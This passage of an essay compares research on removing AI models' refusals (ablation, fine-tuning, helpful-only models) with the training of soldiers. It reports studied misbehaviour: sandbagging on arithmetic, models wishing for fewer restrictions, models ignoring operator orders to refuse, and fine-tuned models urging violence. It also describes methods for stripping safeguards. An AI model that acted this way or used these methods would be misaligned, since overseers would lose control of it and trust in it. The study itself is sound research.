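If this is right, it supports the separable-layer view but weakens the comparison with soldiers. Kilner's soldier hesitates to kill because he believes that killing is wrong, and that belief still troubles him afterwards. OLMo-3's refusals seem not to draw on most of what the model has learned about right and wrong. They are closer to the midbrain reflex that Grossman describes than to a scruple, and removing a reflex should disturb a moral outlook less than training someone to act against that outlook.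 Whether altered models still classify requests as harmful is a separate question, and the answer depends on how the refusals were removed.

The evidence from OLMo-3 is limited. It refused only a quarter of the test requests to begin with, so there was little refusal to remove. The experiment on what drives refusal used only this model, and a less thorough check on Llama found that its refusals do draw on broad moral content. Other researchers have found that pretrained models already refuse many requests, which suggests that post-training strengthens an existing tendency.

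Wollschläger and colleagues showed that changing a model along one direction can affect another even when the two are at right angles, because later layers can mix what earlier layers kept separate. A low similarity between the directions for refusal and moral judgement is encouraging, but only tests of the edited model's behaviour can show that the edit left its judgement alone.

### More than one direction

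A single direction does not fully account for refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues found several directions in the same model that each control refusal independently of the others. They also found cone-shaped regions of up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and related behaviour. Some were refusals to help with crime or hate speech. In others, the model declined because a question was incomplete or asked for something the model couldn't do. The directions for the 11 kinds were clearly different, with typical similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, although the safety refusals resembled each other more than they resembled the rest.

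Yet pushing a model along any of the 11 directions had much the same effect, making it refuse both harmful and harmless requests more often. The directions differed mainly in how the refusals were worded. One led the model to remark that it wasn't human, and another led it to express confusion tersely. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026), a study of Gemma 2 published in November, extends this to requests for a model's hidden instructions. The model could keep refusing these requests but switch to the language it uses to refuse harmful content.

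Joad and colleagues conclude that the different kinds of refusal share a common core but that each also has features of its own. This would explain why the 2024 edit worked so well even though the account of refusal behind it was too simple. It also suggests that refusals can be removed somewhat selectively. When they removed the direction for safety refusals, most of those refusals disappeared, but the models still declined roughly 30 to 50% of the requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond their abilities. An army would want to keep that behaviour, because a soldier who asks about a vehicle the model knows nothing about is better off being told so than getting a confident, made-up answer.

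The persona a model adopts poses a more serious challenge to the separable-layer view. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) pushed the activations of two small models towards a compliant persona. Llama's refusal rate fell from 97.4% to 1.6%, although more than half of its replies were incoherent and only 42% counted as real compliance. The persona direction was close to perpendicular to the refusal direction, so it was not just the refusal direction reversed. Erasing the persona direction at the layer where it had been added brought refusals back to 96.8%, and erasing it two layers later brought them back to 85.9%. Erasing a random direction had no such effect. Zhong and Li conclude that refusal is "not a self-contained safety mechanism", because the persona determines whether the model expresses it.

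Zhong and Li's result shows that changing a model's character can remove its refusals, but not that removing refusals changes its character, which is what would worry an army. In both models, the refusal direction was almost at right angles to the direction associated with the ordinary assistant persona, so erasing it need not disturb that persona much. But training by imitation or reward doesn't act on a chosen direction. It strengthens whatever makes compliance more likely, which could include a general shift towards a more compliant character. Zhong and Li didn't train their models this way, so they can't say how often such a shift happens. Their result does mean that a developer can't tell from a fall in refusals alone whether training has removed only the refusals or changed the model's character.

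### A military model without its refusals

The closest real counterpart to military training is FitzGerald and colleagues' work on EdgeRunner AI's model for soldiers. They argue that a military model must never refuse a legitimate question, because soldiers need accurate information in dangerous situations where time is short. They also argue that war is violent and that people who defend against terrorists have to understand how terrorists operate.

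The company built its model by fine-tuning gpt-oss-20b on military subjects, but this training did not reduce refusals. Both the original model and the military version answered 3.0% of the veterans' 221 questions. In this case the knowledge and the refusals were separate, and the company had to deal with the refusals directly.

Ablation raised the answer rate from 3.0% to 69.5%, slightly higher than the best of the 31 public models in the study. Performance on other military tasks, such as combat medicine, aircraft maintenance and logistics, fell by an average of 2%. An army might accept that loss, but it might be less satisfied that the model still refused 29% of the questions.

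Removing more of the refusals harmed the model's performance much more. A stronger edit achieved an answer rate of 93% but reduced performance on military tasks by 14%. The most drastic edit reduced performance by 34%, and the model then answered only 83% of the veterans' questions. FitzGerald and colleagues read cases where a heavily edited model had gone wrong and found no obvious pattern. The model reasoned at the same length as before but was wrong more often. If refusal were separate from the model's other abilities, removing the last of it should not make the model worse at maintaining aircraft.

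Ablation itself may be partly responsible for the loss of competence. OpenAI used reward training to remove almost all refusals of unsafe requests from gpt-oss, the same family of models, without an obvious loss of scientific ability. OpenAI used different questions and did not test military skills, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a model can lose its refusals without becoming less competent.

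FitzGerald and colleagues regard ablation as a stopgap. They want developers to build military models with specialised training throughout post-training, and perhaps from an intermediate stage before it. This training would leave out the safety examples that teach a model to refuse military questions, so the model would never acquire the unwanted refusals. That goes further than anything an army does to its recruits, who arrive as adults with whatever reluctance their upbringing gave them.

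They think that military models should lose only the safety behaviours that prevent soldiers from carrying out a mission, and that the models can and should keep many others. They mention harassment, deception, impersonation and the disclosure of personal information among the areas that safety training covers. This is much like what armies want from soldiers, who should be ready to kill the enemy but not to rob civilians. This view depends on a model being able to learn one kind of restraint without the other, and the study did not test whether it can.

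The study did measure some effects outside military tasks. The edit that reached 69.5% lowered scores on general tests by an average of 2.3%. Instruction-following improved slightly, but the TruthfulQA score fell by 13%. The model also still refused 57% of a set of harmful prompts unrelated to the military. The edit had therefore not made it willing to help with everything, although this may only be because refusals of more flagrant requests are harder to remove.

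Results from another model, Gemma 3 12B, give more cause for caution. On the prompts used to calibrate the edit, the ablated version's output was statistically very close to the original's. But its average score on the general tests fell by 12.3% and its score on the hardest science questions fell by 27.8%, losses that a developer who checked only the calibration prompts would have missed.

FitzGerald and colleagues did not test for broad misalignment, and the drop in performance on TruthfulQA is not a substitute for such a test. A model might score lower because it has become less cautious or less accurate, without becoming deceptive.

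## The view that narrow harmful training changes a model's whole character

A model trained only to answer more questions is still worth testing for broad misalignment, because narrow training can have broad effects. Researchers have fine-tuned models on flawed computer code and found that the resulting models recommended murder in conversations unrelated to code. In the military comparison, by contrast, the effects of the soldier's training stay within one kind of task. The leading explanation for the models' behavior is that training changed the character the model was playing, which changed everything the character said.

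### The insecure-code experiment

Quanta Magazine reports that researchers at Truthful AI made the discovery by accident while studying how well models can describe their own behavior. They had fine-tuned models on risky choices, such as taking a 50% chance of $100 over a certain $50. The models then described their own approach as "bold" and "risk-seeking", although words like "risk" did not appear in the training data. The researchers then repeated the experiment with bad code.

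The researchers put together 6,000 examples, each pairing a simple programming request, such as a function that copies a file, with code that contained a security hole. According to Dubiński and colleagues, the users never asked for insecure code, and the answers didn't warn them about it. After fine-tuning on these examples, GPT-4o wrote insecure code, as expected. It rated the security of its code at 15 out of 100 and its own alignment at only 40, and the researchers began to wonder whether the alignment rating was accurate.

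One of the researchers, Anna Sztyber-Betley, suggested asking the model for a napalm recipe, and it refused. But it gave alarming answers to harmless questions. It wrote that AIs should enslave humans, praised the Nazis, and advised a user who was fed up with their husband to bake him muffins laced with antifreeze.

So this model had kept at least some of its refusals but lost its good character. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, saw the same pattern in a model they trained on risky financial advice. It gave harmful answers to harmless questions, but its results on a standard test of harmful requests hardly changed. Refusing and being well-meaning are evidently separate in a model. That is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to remove a model's refusals and keep it well-meaning, though it doesn't prove that a model can lose the first without the second.

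The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave malicious answers 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers selected, and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. The original GPT-4o almost never did. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the effect less often, and GPT-4o mini showed it only when asked for code. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o, the model got worse on all six of their tests, and most of all on deception.

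Other training sets produce malicious answers more often than insecure code does. Models fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports gave such answers up to 40% of the time, and the answers made more sense. Another set consisted of numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666 and the neo-Nazi code 1488. A model trained on these suggested scamming, stealing and lying to make money quickly. Writing down a number harms nobody, so this model can't have learned a general habit of doing harm by practising one harmful act. It seems to have learned something about the kind of speaker who favours such numbers.

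### Training examples as evidence about a character

Anthropic has set out this idea most fully. In its account, post-training selects one of the many characters the network can already play, the Assistant, and fine-tuning continues to adjust that character. For a training example with prompt x and answer y, Anthropic asks "What sort of character would say y in response to x?" and predicts that training on the example will make the Assistant more like that character. For example, a programmer who slips security holes into other people's software is probably not a competent and ethical assistant. Since the same Assistant answers questions about code, marriage and history, a change in its character affects its answers to all of them.

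A calculation with invented numbers shows why the training set needn't mention murder or Nazis. Suppose the odds are 99 to 1 at the start that the Assistant is well-meaning rather than malicious, and that a malicious programmer is ten times as likely as a well-meaning one to leave an unannounced hole in the code. By Bayes' rule, each independent example multiplies the odds of malice by ten, so after three examples they are

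(1/99) × 10 × 10 × 10 ≈ 10

or about ten to one in favour of malice. A network doesn't literally do this sum, and real training sets have thousands of examples that resemble each other. But the arithmetic also shows what the account takes to be decisive. If the user had asked for insecure code, both kinds of programmer would have written it, the multiplier would be one, and the odds would stay where they were. Anthropic uses this reasoning to explain why training on requested insecure code does much less damage. A soldier's killing is requested too, so the account doesn't imply that military training should make soldiers dangerous at home.

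The same reasoning also explains cases that don't involve harm, which a theory about harmful training alone could not. Researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it then gave the number of US states as 38. A person who uses those names probably lives in the nineteenth century, when the country had 38 states.

The account's breadth is also a weakness, because with so many characters available, one will fit almost any result after the fact. Training on insecure code could just as well have suggested a careless programmer as a murderous one, and a merely careless assistant would not want to enslave anybody. The account needs independent evidence that a model contains such characters and that fine-tuning switches between them.

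### Finding the character in the activations

Some of that evidence comes from OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025). OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into many features, each tending to respond to a recognisable kind of text. Its earlier work had found that some features for unpleasant characters became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice. This time it looked at features that had become less active. The feature whose activity fell the most normally responds to plain instructional prose, and most strongly to the marker that opens the assistant's reply. When OpenAI increased this feature's activity again, malicious answers fell below 1% in all of its misaligned models, and the answers stayed coherent.

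Training on bad advice therefore seems to strengthen an unpleasant character in a model and weaken its usual helpful one. Turning up the unpleasant features made a previously well-behaved model malicious, but turning down the helpful ones mostly had little effect.

OpenAI chose its features by comparing models before and after the harmful training, whereas Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for the character before any harmful training. Nadaf used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with 14 billion parameters, and ran the same answer through it twice. One run began with an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless, and the other with an instruction describing the speaker as carefully cautious. Because the answer was the same both times, any difference in the activations during the answer came from the description of the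 speaker.

Nadaf repeated this in four unrelated domains, including code and sport. In each one, a few directions out of 5,120 captured the difference. Together these directions form a subspace, and the subspaces from the four domains overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would. The model appears to represent recklessness in much the same way whatever the subject, and the persona account depends on this to explain how training on one topic affects the others.

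Nadaf then removed the shared subspace from the model's activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice, using the same kind of subtraction that erases a refusal direction. In a separate test, Nadaf added the subspace to a model with no harmful training.

| Treatment | Broadly misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Harmful fine-tuning only | 27.7% |
| Harmful fine-tuning with a random subspace removed | 27.5% |
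| Harmful fine-tuning with the persona subspace removed | 0.0% |
| No fine-tuning, persona subspace added at increasing strength | 0.0% rising to 45.4% |

This is stronger evidence than a correlation. The subspace existed before the training, the model didn't become misaligned without it, and adding it was enough to produce misalignment. Adding a random direction of the same size had no effect.

However, the model without the subspace also failed to learn the bad advice that Nadaf was training it to give. Its score on that narrow task fell from 0.902 to zero, so the experiment doesn't show how to teach a model one harmful behaviour without the rest. The military equivalent would be keeping recruits gentle at home by making them unable to learn to fight. Nadaf concedes that the procedure may have removed the model's ability to represent a bad character at all. Removing the subspace after the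 harmful training was also less effective, eliminating only about 36% of the misalignment.

The evidence that the model responds to the intention behind an example is weaker. The first step of training on insecure code pushed the model only about 7% more strongly towards malicious answers than the first step on the same code presented as teaching material. After full training, the model's actual answers didn't show the expected difference between the two versions. Much of the shift came from fine-tuning of any kind, including on harmless conversation. These results all come from one model of modest size, in which insecure code has only a weak effect.

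### Explanations from the training process

Schreiber and Goldstein think emergent misalignment comes from training too long. They saved copies of their models at intervals during fine-tuning and tested each copy for skill at writing insecure code and for misalignment. The skill appeared before the misalignment. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task after eight training steps, or about 1,000 examples, and showed no significant misalignment until later. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the skill.

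This is hard to explain with the simplest version of the persona account. A thousand examples of covert sabotage should be plenty of evidence about somebody's character, yet the model learned to write the sabotage and still gave decent answers about everything else. Perhaps the character begins to shift before the answers change. Using a finer measure than counting bad answers, Nadaf detected a slight push towards misalignment at the first training step, but in a different model.

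Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, are less hopeful about avoiding the problem. They found that the more closely a model fitted its harmful training data, the more misaligned it generally became. They tried various schedules for speeding up and slowing down the training, but none produced a model that fitted the data equally well and behaved much better elsewhere. The two results can both be right, because a model may write insecure code competently well before it has fitted every detail of the examples. Schreiber and Goldstein's remedy is to stop training between those two points. An army that needed only competence could accept that, but one that wanted the last small gains in performance would be taking a risk.

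Another possibility is that fine-tuning makes the model forget the good behaviour it learned in post-training, so that the habits of the pretrained network return. Zhang and colleagues compared misaligned models with their pretrained versions, question by question. If forgetting were the whole explanation, both should have done badly on the same questions and to a similar degree. But their scores correlated only weakly, at about 0.3 on the larger question sets, and their overall scores usually differed. Forgetting may contribute, but the content of the new examples clearly matters too.

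Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) make the most direct challenge to the persona account in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They argue that harmful training affects a model's answers to other prompts more when those prompts resemble the training data. Before any harmful training, they measured the distance in the model's activations between the centre of the training prompts and each of 822 prompts from real users. They then fine-tuned the model and scored its answers for evil. Across 12 combinations of model and training set, the correlation between distance and evil averaged −0.73, so answers tended to be less evil the further a prompt was from the training data. The models showed almost no such pattern before fine-tuning.

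Similarity here includes form as well as subject. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as snippets of code, and insecure code as advice, without changing the content. Such changes cut misalignment by about half on average. The original advice was formatted as a chat, like the test questions, which may partly explain why bad advice causes misalignment to spread further than bad code does. If the training had simply revealed a wicked character, the format of the training data shouldn't matter so much.

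Li and colleagues also compared fine-tuned models with models they had only instructed to be evil. On average, the instructed models were about equally evil at any distance (a correlation of −0.08), and Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning does not install a general evil persona. But that average combines +0.69 for one model with −0.66 for another, and the second model behaved almost exactly the same when instructed as when fine-tuned. A character could also depend on the setting, as people's characters do to some extent, and Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models learn conditional personas of this kind.

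Still, the finding changes the contrast with soldiers. If the harm fades as prompts become less like the training data, then harmful training affects a model beyond the training context without changing its whole character. An army could expect the model to behave worst on tasks that resemble the harmful training and better as tasks become less similar. But it would have to measure similarity using the model's activations, because a question that looks unrelated to the training data may still produce similar activations.

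### How much the measurements can bear

Almost every number so far depends on a language model judging another model's answers to a fairly small set of questions. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored a model's existing answers using different judges and different rules for borderline cases. The share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. Differences of a few percentage points between two studies may therefore reflect only differences in scoring.

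Gupta and colleagues also fine-tuned a small Llama model on two sets of odd but harmless material. It gave misaligned answers 5.9% of the time after training on unpopular tastes and 4.5% of the time after training on scatological text. The first figure matches the rate for insecure code on the larger question set, though the models and tests differed. Some of the misalignment attributed to harmful training may therefore come from training on anything strange. A believer in personas can reply that strange tastes suggest a strange character, but an account that flexible is hard to refute. Gupta and colleagues also want researchers to check more carefully whether a model has become malicious or only worse at answering.

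Rao and colleagues found that differences in answer length can distort studies of recovery. They trained a model alternately on risky and safe financial advice, and at first a few dozen safe examples seemed to restore its good behavior and protect it against further training on bad advice. Then they noticed that their safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once they matched the lengths, much of the rapid recovery disappeared and the model could be corrupted again. This weakens claims about repair more than claims about the original effect, which they had reproduced.

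Domingues and colleagues built a benchmark, EMERGE, that addresses many of these complaints. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 harmful datasets in the same way and tested them with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour. For each model, they left out test items on the subject of its training. For 12 of the 13 datasets, they also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers. Two judges from different companies scored everything, and the researchers ran separate tests for loss of ability.

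To compare behaviours that start from different levels, EMERGE reports how much of the available room for deterioration a model has used up. If r is the rate of bad answers before fine-tuning and r′ the rate afterwards, the score is

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A rise from 50% to 70% therefore scores 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and no change scores zero.

The control models scored close to zero, so the harmful answers had caused the damage, not the prompts or fine-tuning as such. This is the best evidence yet that emergent misalignment is real and isn't just forgetting. But its size varied enormously. Averaged over all 13 sets, Ministral 3 14B scored 0.565 and Qwen3.8-27B scored 0.001. Ministral also lost nearly seven percentage points on the tests of ability, which may account for part of its score. The two newest models were the least affected, but that may not mean developers have solved the problem. In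 Qwen's case, the method of fine-tuning may have modified too little of an unusual network.

The average refusal rate changed by no more than about six percentage points in any of the eight models, including those whose conduct got much worse. Judging a model's character by its refusals would therefore have missed most of the damage.

The benchmark also gives evidence on whether the whole character changes. The traditional eight questions track the overall amount of damage well but are a much weaker guide to its kind. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.2 on at least one of the eight behaviours. Models trained on insecure code, the dataset that made the phenomenon famous, averaged 0.00 on the eight questions across these open models, but their discrimination score rose by 0.18. Gemma 4 31B became considerably more deceptive,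 with a score of 0.425, while barely changing in any other respect.

If the training gave the model a single villainous character, the results would not be so uneven. It is plausible that different training sets bring out different characters, some mainly deceptive and others mainly bigoted, but this is a weaker claim than the dramatic early examples suggested. It may be no more reassuring for an army, because a model that is deceptive but otherwise pleasant would be harder to catch than one that praises Hitler.

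### A test prompted by a military dispute

In early 2026 these findings became relevant to a dispute over military AI. Anthropic insisted that its military contracts forbid the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The US Department of War objected, and on February 27 Anthropic was designated a supply-chain risk. A few researchers worried that training models for such purposes might make them misaligned in general, and ran a small experiment to test this.

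The researchers fine-tuned copies of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on three sets of 3,000 examples. Two sets showed disregard for privacy, one mildly and one strongly, and the third encouraged rash action without human approval. They generated the examples with another model whose refusals had already been removed. They then asked each copy questions such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and counted an answer as emergently misaligned only if it was coherent, bad and unrelated to the training material.

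The original model gave such answers 0.25% of the time. After training, the rate was 11.25% with the strong privacy-erosion set, 0.25% with the mild one and zero with the set on rash autonomy. The first result is large enough to take seriously, even from one small model. The other two surprised the researchers, who had expected at least some effect. Training a model on behaviour that sounds alarming evidently doesn't always make it worse in general.

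But the training data consisted of wrong or irresponsible answers to users, such as advice not to turn on two-factor authentication, rather than examples of authorised military work. The strong privacy set resembles bad medical advice, because the assistant harms the person who asked it for help. A model that helps an intelligence analyst search intercepted messages may be doing something objectionable, but it is serving its user. The autonomy set didn't involve weapons either, so its zero result is no reassurance about weapons.

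The same mismatch affects most of the comparison with soldiers. The closest human counterpart to the insecure-code model is a medic trained to secretly poison his patients, and no army claims that such a medic would be safe at home. A fairer test would be to train a model to give accurate help with violent or intrusive work to people who ask for it.

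## Whether removing refusals causes broad misalignment

Evans (2025) reported in *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk given two months after researchers discovered the effect, that the misaligned model, which they had trained on insecure code, still refused most harmful requests. Its misalignment was therefore not simply a loss of refusals. The researchers also fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4o to accept harmful requests, and that copy gave almost no misaligned answers to the eight neutral questions that had drawn such answers from the insecure-code model.

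The benchmark by Domingues and colleagues showed the same separation in newer models, and two versions of Gemma 3 refused slightly more often after becoming misaligned.

This weakens the apparent contradiction with soldiers. The model that learned to comply is more like a soldier than the one that learned to act against its users, and, as with soldiers, what it learned didn't seem to affect its behavior more broadly.

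But the comparison was uneven. The blogger yongzx, in *"Emergent misalignment" vs "Jailbroken models"*, notes that harmful requests made up only 2% of the compliant model's training examples and the rest were benign, whereas every example in the insecure-code set was bad. Evans's own explanation of emergent misalignment suggests that this difference matters a great deal. He thinks each bad example makes the assistant slightly more malicious, and that the malice becomes general because nothing in the training set counteracts it. In the compliant model's training set, nearly every example did counteract it. The experiment therefore can't show what happens to a model whose trainers concentrate on compliance, as the makers of helpful-only models do.

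### Helpful-only models

In 2026, researchers with access to some of Anthropic's internal models tested five models from which developers had removed refusals. Three were helpful-only versions of Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The other two were Jinx, a helpful-only version of the open model Qwen3-32B, and a copy of Qwen3.5 altered by refusal-direction ablation.

Jinx gave the worst answers to the same eight neutral questions. It often recommended dangerous or criminal acts and expressed a wish for world domination, and it occasionally invented an instruction to ignore human laws and values. Sonnet 4 gave misaligned answers much less often, and these mostly expressed a wish for fewer restrictions or safety filters so that it could assist users better. A model could plausibly learn this preference from training against refusals, just as a soldier who has learned to fight might want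 looser rules of engagement. But the preference could be dangerous in a very capable model.

The ablated Qwen model was also somewhat misaligned. This is some evidence against the view that ablation removes refusals and leaves everything else in place, since ablation involves no examples from which a model could learn bad conduct. Sonnet 4.5 provides little evidence either way because it still often refused harmful requests. The modified Opus 4.5 had a different fault. When given a goal and information suggesting that a good score on simple arithmetic problems would interfere with it, the model deliberately did badly much more often than the ordinary Opus 4.5 did.

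Most of these models also kept helping with harmful requests when their operator instructed them to refuse, although they could follow other instructions. An army would find this weakness at least as worrying as the previous one, because an officer needs soldiers who will stop shooting when he tells them to. A model with this weakness has lost the ability to refuse on command as well as an unwanted inhibition.

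Removing refusals can also reveal the effects of other training. Qwen models avoid subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. On a set of questions about such subjects, the ordinary Qwen3.5 either refused or gave the party's line 93.5% of the time when it reasoned before answering. The ablated version gave the party's line 96.5% of the time and never refused. Ablation made the model repeat propaganda more often, so an army could not rely on it to get franker answers from this model on these subjects.

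### Training against refusals

The developers of the five models haven't published their training methods, so the differences between the models are hard to interpret. The researchers therefore trained their own, starting from Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models. They fine-tuned each on answers that complied with harmful requests and then rewarded it for complying. They also included mathematics problems to preserve the models' general ability.

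The resulting models showed some misalignment, which generally grew with training. Haiku's misalignment was subtle. The model often said it wished for greater capabilities, but only occasionally gave a highly inappropriate answer unprovoked. In a control experiment, the researchers replaced the harmful material with the same amount of benign data. The control models still complied with few harmful requests and showed no egregious misalignment, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the effect.

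This is the most direct evidence for Schreiber and Goldstein's warning about a defence ministry that trains away excessive refusals, but it supports only a milder version. A Haiku model that expresses a wish to be more capable is far from one that deceives its users and sabotages systems. Jinx is closer, but only its developers know what else went into its training.

The amount of misalignment also depends on how the compliant answers are written. The researchers trained one Qwen model on three models' answers to the same harmful prompts. They had checked that all the answers were harmful, yet the amount of misalignment varied with which model had written them.

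Another researcher, who ran a week-long informal experiment of the same kind, offers a possible reason. Answers that gave plain, neutral instructions caused much less misalignment than openly obedient or enthusiastic ones. Requests about weapons, drugs and sabotage were enough to cause most of the effect, and adding requests about torture and genocide didn't increase it. Ablation didn't change the model's other tendencies in this experiment, which conflicts with the result for the ablated Qwen3.5. However, the ablation also left some refusals in place.

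The importance of tone fits the persona account. A chemistry textbook and a terrorist could both explain how an explosive works, so a flat explanation is much weaker evidence about the speaker's character than delight in explaining it to a would-be bomber. If the result holds up in a proper study, a military developer should write its training answers in the style of a field manual. Armies face a similar choice between teaching recruits to kill as a duty and teaching them to enjoy it, and Grossman's account of boot camp contains some of both.

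Training against refusals often produced more misalignment when the researchers began with a pretrained network instead of a finished assistant. This is a problem for the proposal by FitzGerald and colleagues to build military models that never learn the unwanted refusals. Their proposal would leave out only some of the safety examples, so the resulting models might become less misaligned than the pretrained networks did. But ordinary post-training seems to give a model some protection against becoming misaligned when it later learns to comply, and a developer who leaves out too much of that training could lose the protection.

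### Giving the model a character

The researchers then tried to give their compliant models a coherent character. They wrote a constitution, a document describing how a well-behaved helpful-only assistant thinks and acts, and trained the models on questions and answers about it. They also trained some of the models on synthetic documents based on the constitution.

Misalignment fell, but the models still complied with harmful requests at a high rate. They also became better at refusing when instructed to. A model can therefore lose its refusals without becoming broadly misaligned, but it may need deliberate training in how to behave without them.

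Testing Grossman's claim about discipline would require a comparison close to this one, but nobody has made it with soldiers. The models that had only learned to comply behaved worse than those that had also learned a character. This supports what his theory would predict about models, but it isn't evidence about whether he is right about people, and character training differs from military discipline.

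The remedy was incomplete. The models still often agreed with users who expressed delusions, even though the researchers had trained them not to. Those trained on the synthetic documents deliberately failed arithmetic problems more often than before, sometimes to pursue a goal nobody had given them, such as getting deployed. All the character-trained models were more misaligned when they answered without reasoning first.

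Helpful-only models also showed less sympathy. If a user mentions a bereavement and then asks an unrelated question, an ordinary assistant almost always offers some sympathy before answering, while many helpful-only models just answer. Instructing them to be compassionate partly corrected this.

The researchers also considered whether the character training had hidden the misalignment instead of removing it. They gave the models harmful requests, then asked questions designed to reveal a desire for power. The models trained on synthetic documents became slightly more misaligned after the harmful requests, but remained much less misaligned than other helpful-only models. In less formal searches, the researchers found no hidden trigger that worked consistently.

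### What each method does to the rest of the model

The helpful-only study combined imitation with reward, so it can't show which one caused the damage. Kabir and Tiganj applied imitation, reward and ablation separately to the same two models, and also gave the altered models the ETHICS tests. In one part, the models judge whether a character in a short scenario displays a particular virtue or vice. In another, they make everyday moral judgements. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on these two parts, on TruthfulQA and on school mathematics.

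| Model and method | Virtue | Everyday morality | TruthfulQA | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 87.0 | 70.8 | 55.0 | 84.6 |
| Llama, ablation | 87.4 | 66.9 | 50.8 | 84.2 |
| Llama, reward | 70.2 | 62.1 | 45.0 | 81.5 |
| Llama, imitation | 35.2 | 52.2 | 41.4 | 0.7 |
| Qwen, original | 92.2 | 72.3 | 62.9 | 71.3 |
| Qwen, ablation | 91.3 | 68.1 | 60.2 | 69.4 |
| Qwen, reward | 92.2 | 72.7 | 60.0 | 69.4 |
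| Qwen, imitation | 80.1 | 55.1 | 45.9 | 9.1 |

Imitation lowered Llama's virtue score, but it also left the model unable to do school mathematics and cut its score on a standard programming test from 68.3 to zero. Random guessing would get about half of the virtue questions right, so a score of 35.2 suggests that the model had got stuck on one answer, not that it had adopted bad values. A gentler form of imitation might do much less harm. Kabir and Tiganj used only 64 harmful prompts, and none of the mathematics problems that the helpful-only study included to protect general ability.

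Reward training lowered Llama's mathematics score by only three points, but it lowered its virtue score by 17 and its score on a test of social bias by 15. Since the model was still competent, the training must have affected its moral judgement more specifically than general damage would. But the same method did not change Qwen's moral scores. Whether learning to comply affects a model's moral judgement seems to depend partly on the model, and two models aren't enough to show why.

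Ablation had little effect on the virtue scores, but both models lost about four points on everyday morality. Reblitz-Richardson found a two-point loss in OLMo-3 on a different test. Qwen's score for recognising hateful statements fell by 15 points after ablation, while Llama's fell by only two.

These tests are a limited guide to conduct, because a model can correctly identify cruelty in a story and still behave cruelly. Two other parts of ETHICS, on justice and duty, were even less informative, because the original models scored about 50% on them and so had little ability to lose. Kabir and Tiganj also gave the models personality questionnaires designed for people, including one that measures narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy. The answers changed most after imitation, though Llama's answers about those three traits also shifted noticeably after reward training. Kabir and Tiganj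 treat the answers as descriptions of how a model responds to standard prompts, not as evidence that it has a personality.

*Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (Halloran, 2026) compared ablation with fine-tuning in six models of 4 to 14 billion parameters. The fine-tuning set was 98% benign text and 2% harmful answers, the same proportions as the set for the compliant GPT-4o. On average, fine-tuning reduced general ability by 13.4% and ablation by 2.2%. The models also summarised long conversations, and a grader checked whether each summary contained anything the conversation didn't support. The share of summaries with such errors rose by 41 percentage points after fine-tuning and fell by nearly two after ablation.

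The benign text in Halloran's training set came from book passages, and the models trained on the whole set five times. There was no control trained on the passages alone, so either the passages or the harmful answers could have caused the damage. The comparison also favored ablation in some models because it removed fewer refusals. One reasoning model still refused 71% of harmful requests after ablation, down from 81%.

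### A more optimistic adviser

A general test of ability or morality could easily miss a change in how a model makes decisions. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, looked for such changes in a task that has nothing to do with refusal. Each model played the research director of an investment fund and had to say whether a share would rise or fall the following week. It received a set of analysts' reports and the transcript of a debate about the share. Fafuła used 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange over 18 weeks and repeated each decision five times. Two ordinary models and their ablated versions thus made 21,600 decisions between them:

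60 companies × 18 weeks × 5 repetitions × 4 models = 21,600

Nobody can reliably predict weekly share prices, so a consistent difference between two models would reflect their inclinations rather than their skill. The ordinary models never refused to make a decision, so a greater willingness to answer couldn't explain a difference between them and the ablated versions.

The ablated models were more optimistic. After ablation, Gemma 4 predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often, and Qwen3 7.4 points more often. The rising market doesn't explain this, because each pair of models saw the same evidence, and the ablated versions were also more optimistic in weeks when the market fell. Both ablated models used fewer words expressing uncertainty when asked to argue against their own decisions. But only Qwen's stated confidence rose, by 0.109 on a scale from 0 to 1, while Gemma's fell by a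 tiny 0.008.

Fafuła calls the concern a "behavioral cousin" of emergent misalignment. In both, a narrow change to a model affects its behaviour in an unrelated task. But Domingues and colleagues also require the new behaviour to be misaligned, and expecting a share to rise is not malicious. If ablation had made both models reckless in character, their confidence would probably also have changed in the same direction.

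An army should still care about the result, because a model that has become more optimistic and less likely to mention doubts could mislead a staff officer who asks whether an attack will succeed. Like an overconfident officer, the model would be a poor adviser but not a traitor. The remedy would also differ from the remedy for disloyalty, since the army could measure the optimism and correct for it.

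The study tested only one kind of decision, in Polish, and used ablated models from a single supplier. The optimism might be part of a more general cheerfulness. The study also didn't compare ablation with an equally large edit in a random direction, like the one Nadaf used when studying personas, so it isn't clear whether the optimism comes from removing refusals in particular or from editing the parameters at all.

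### A court that needed fewer refusals

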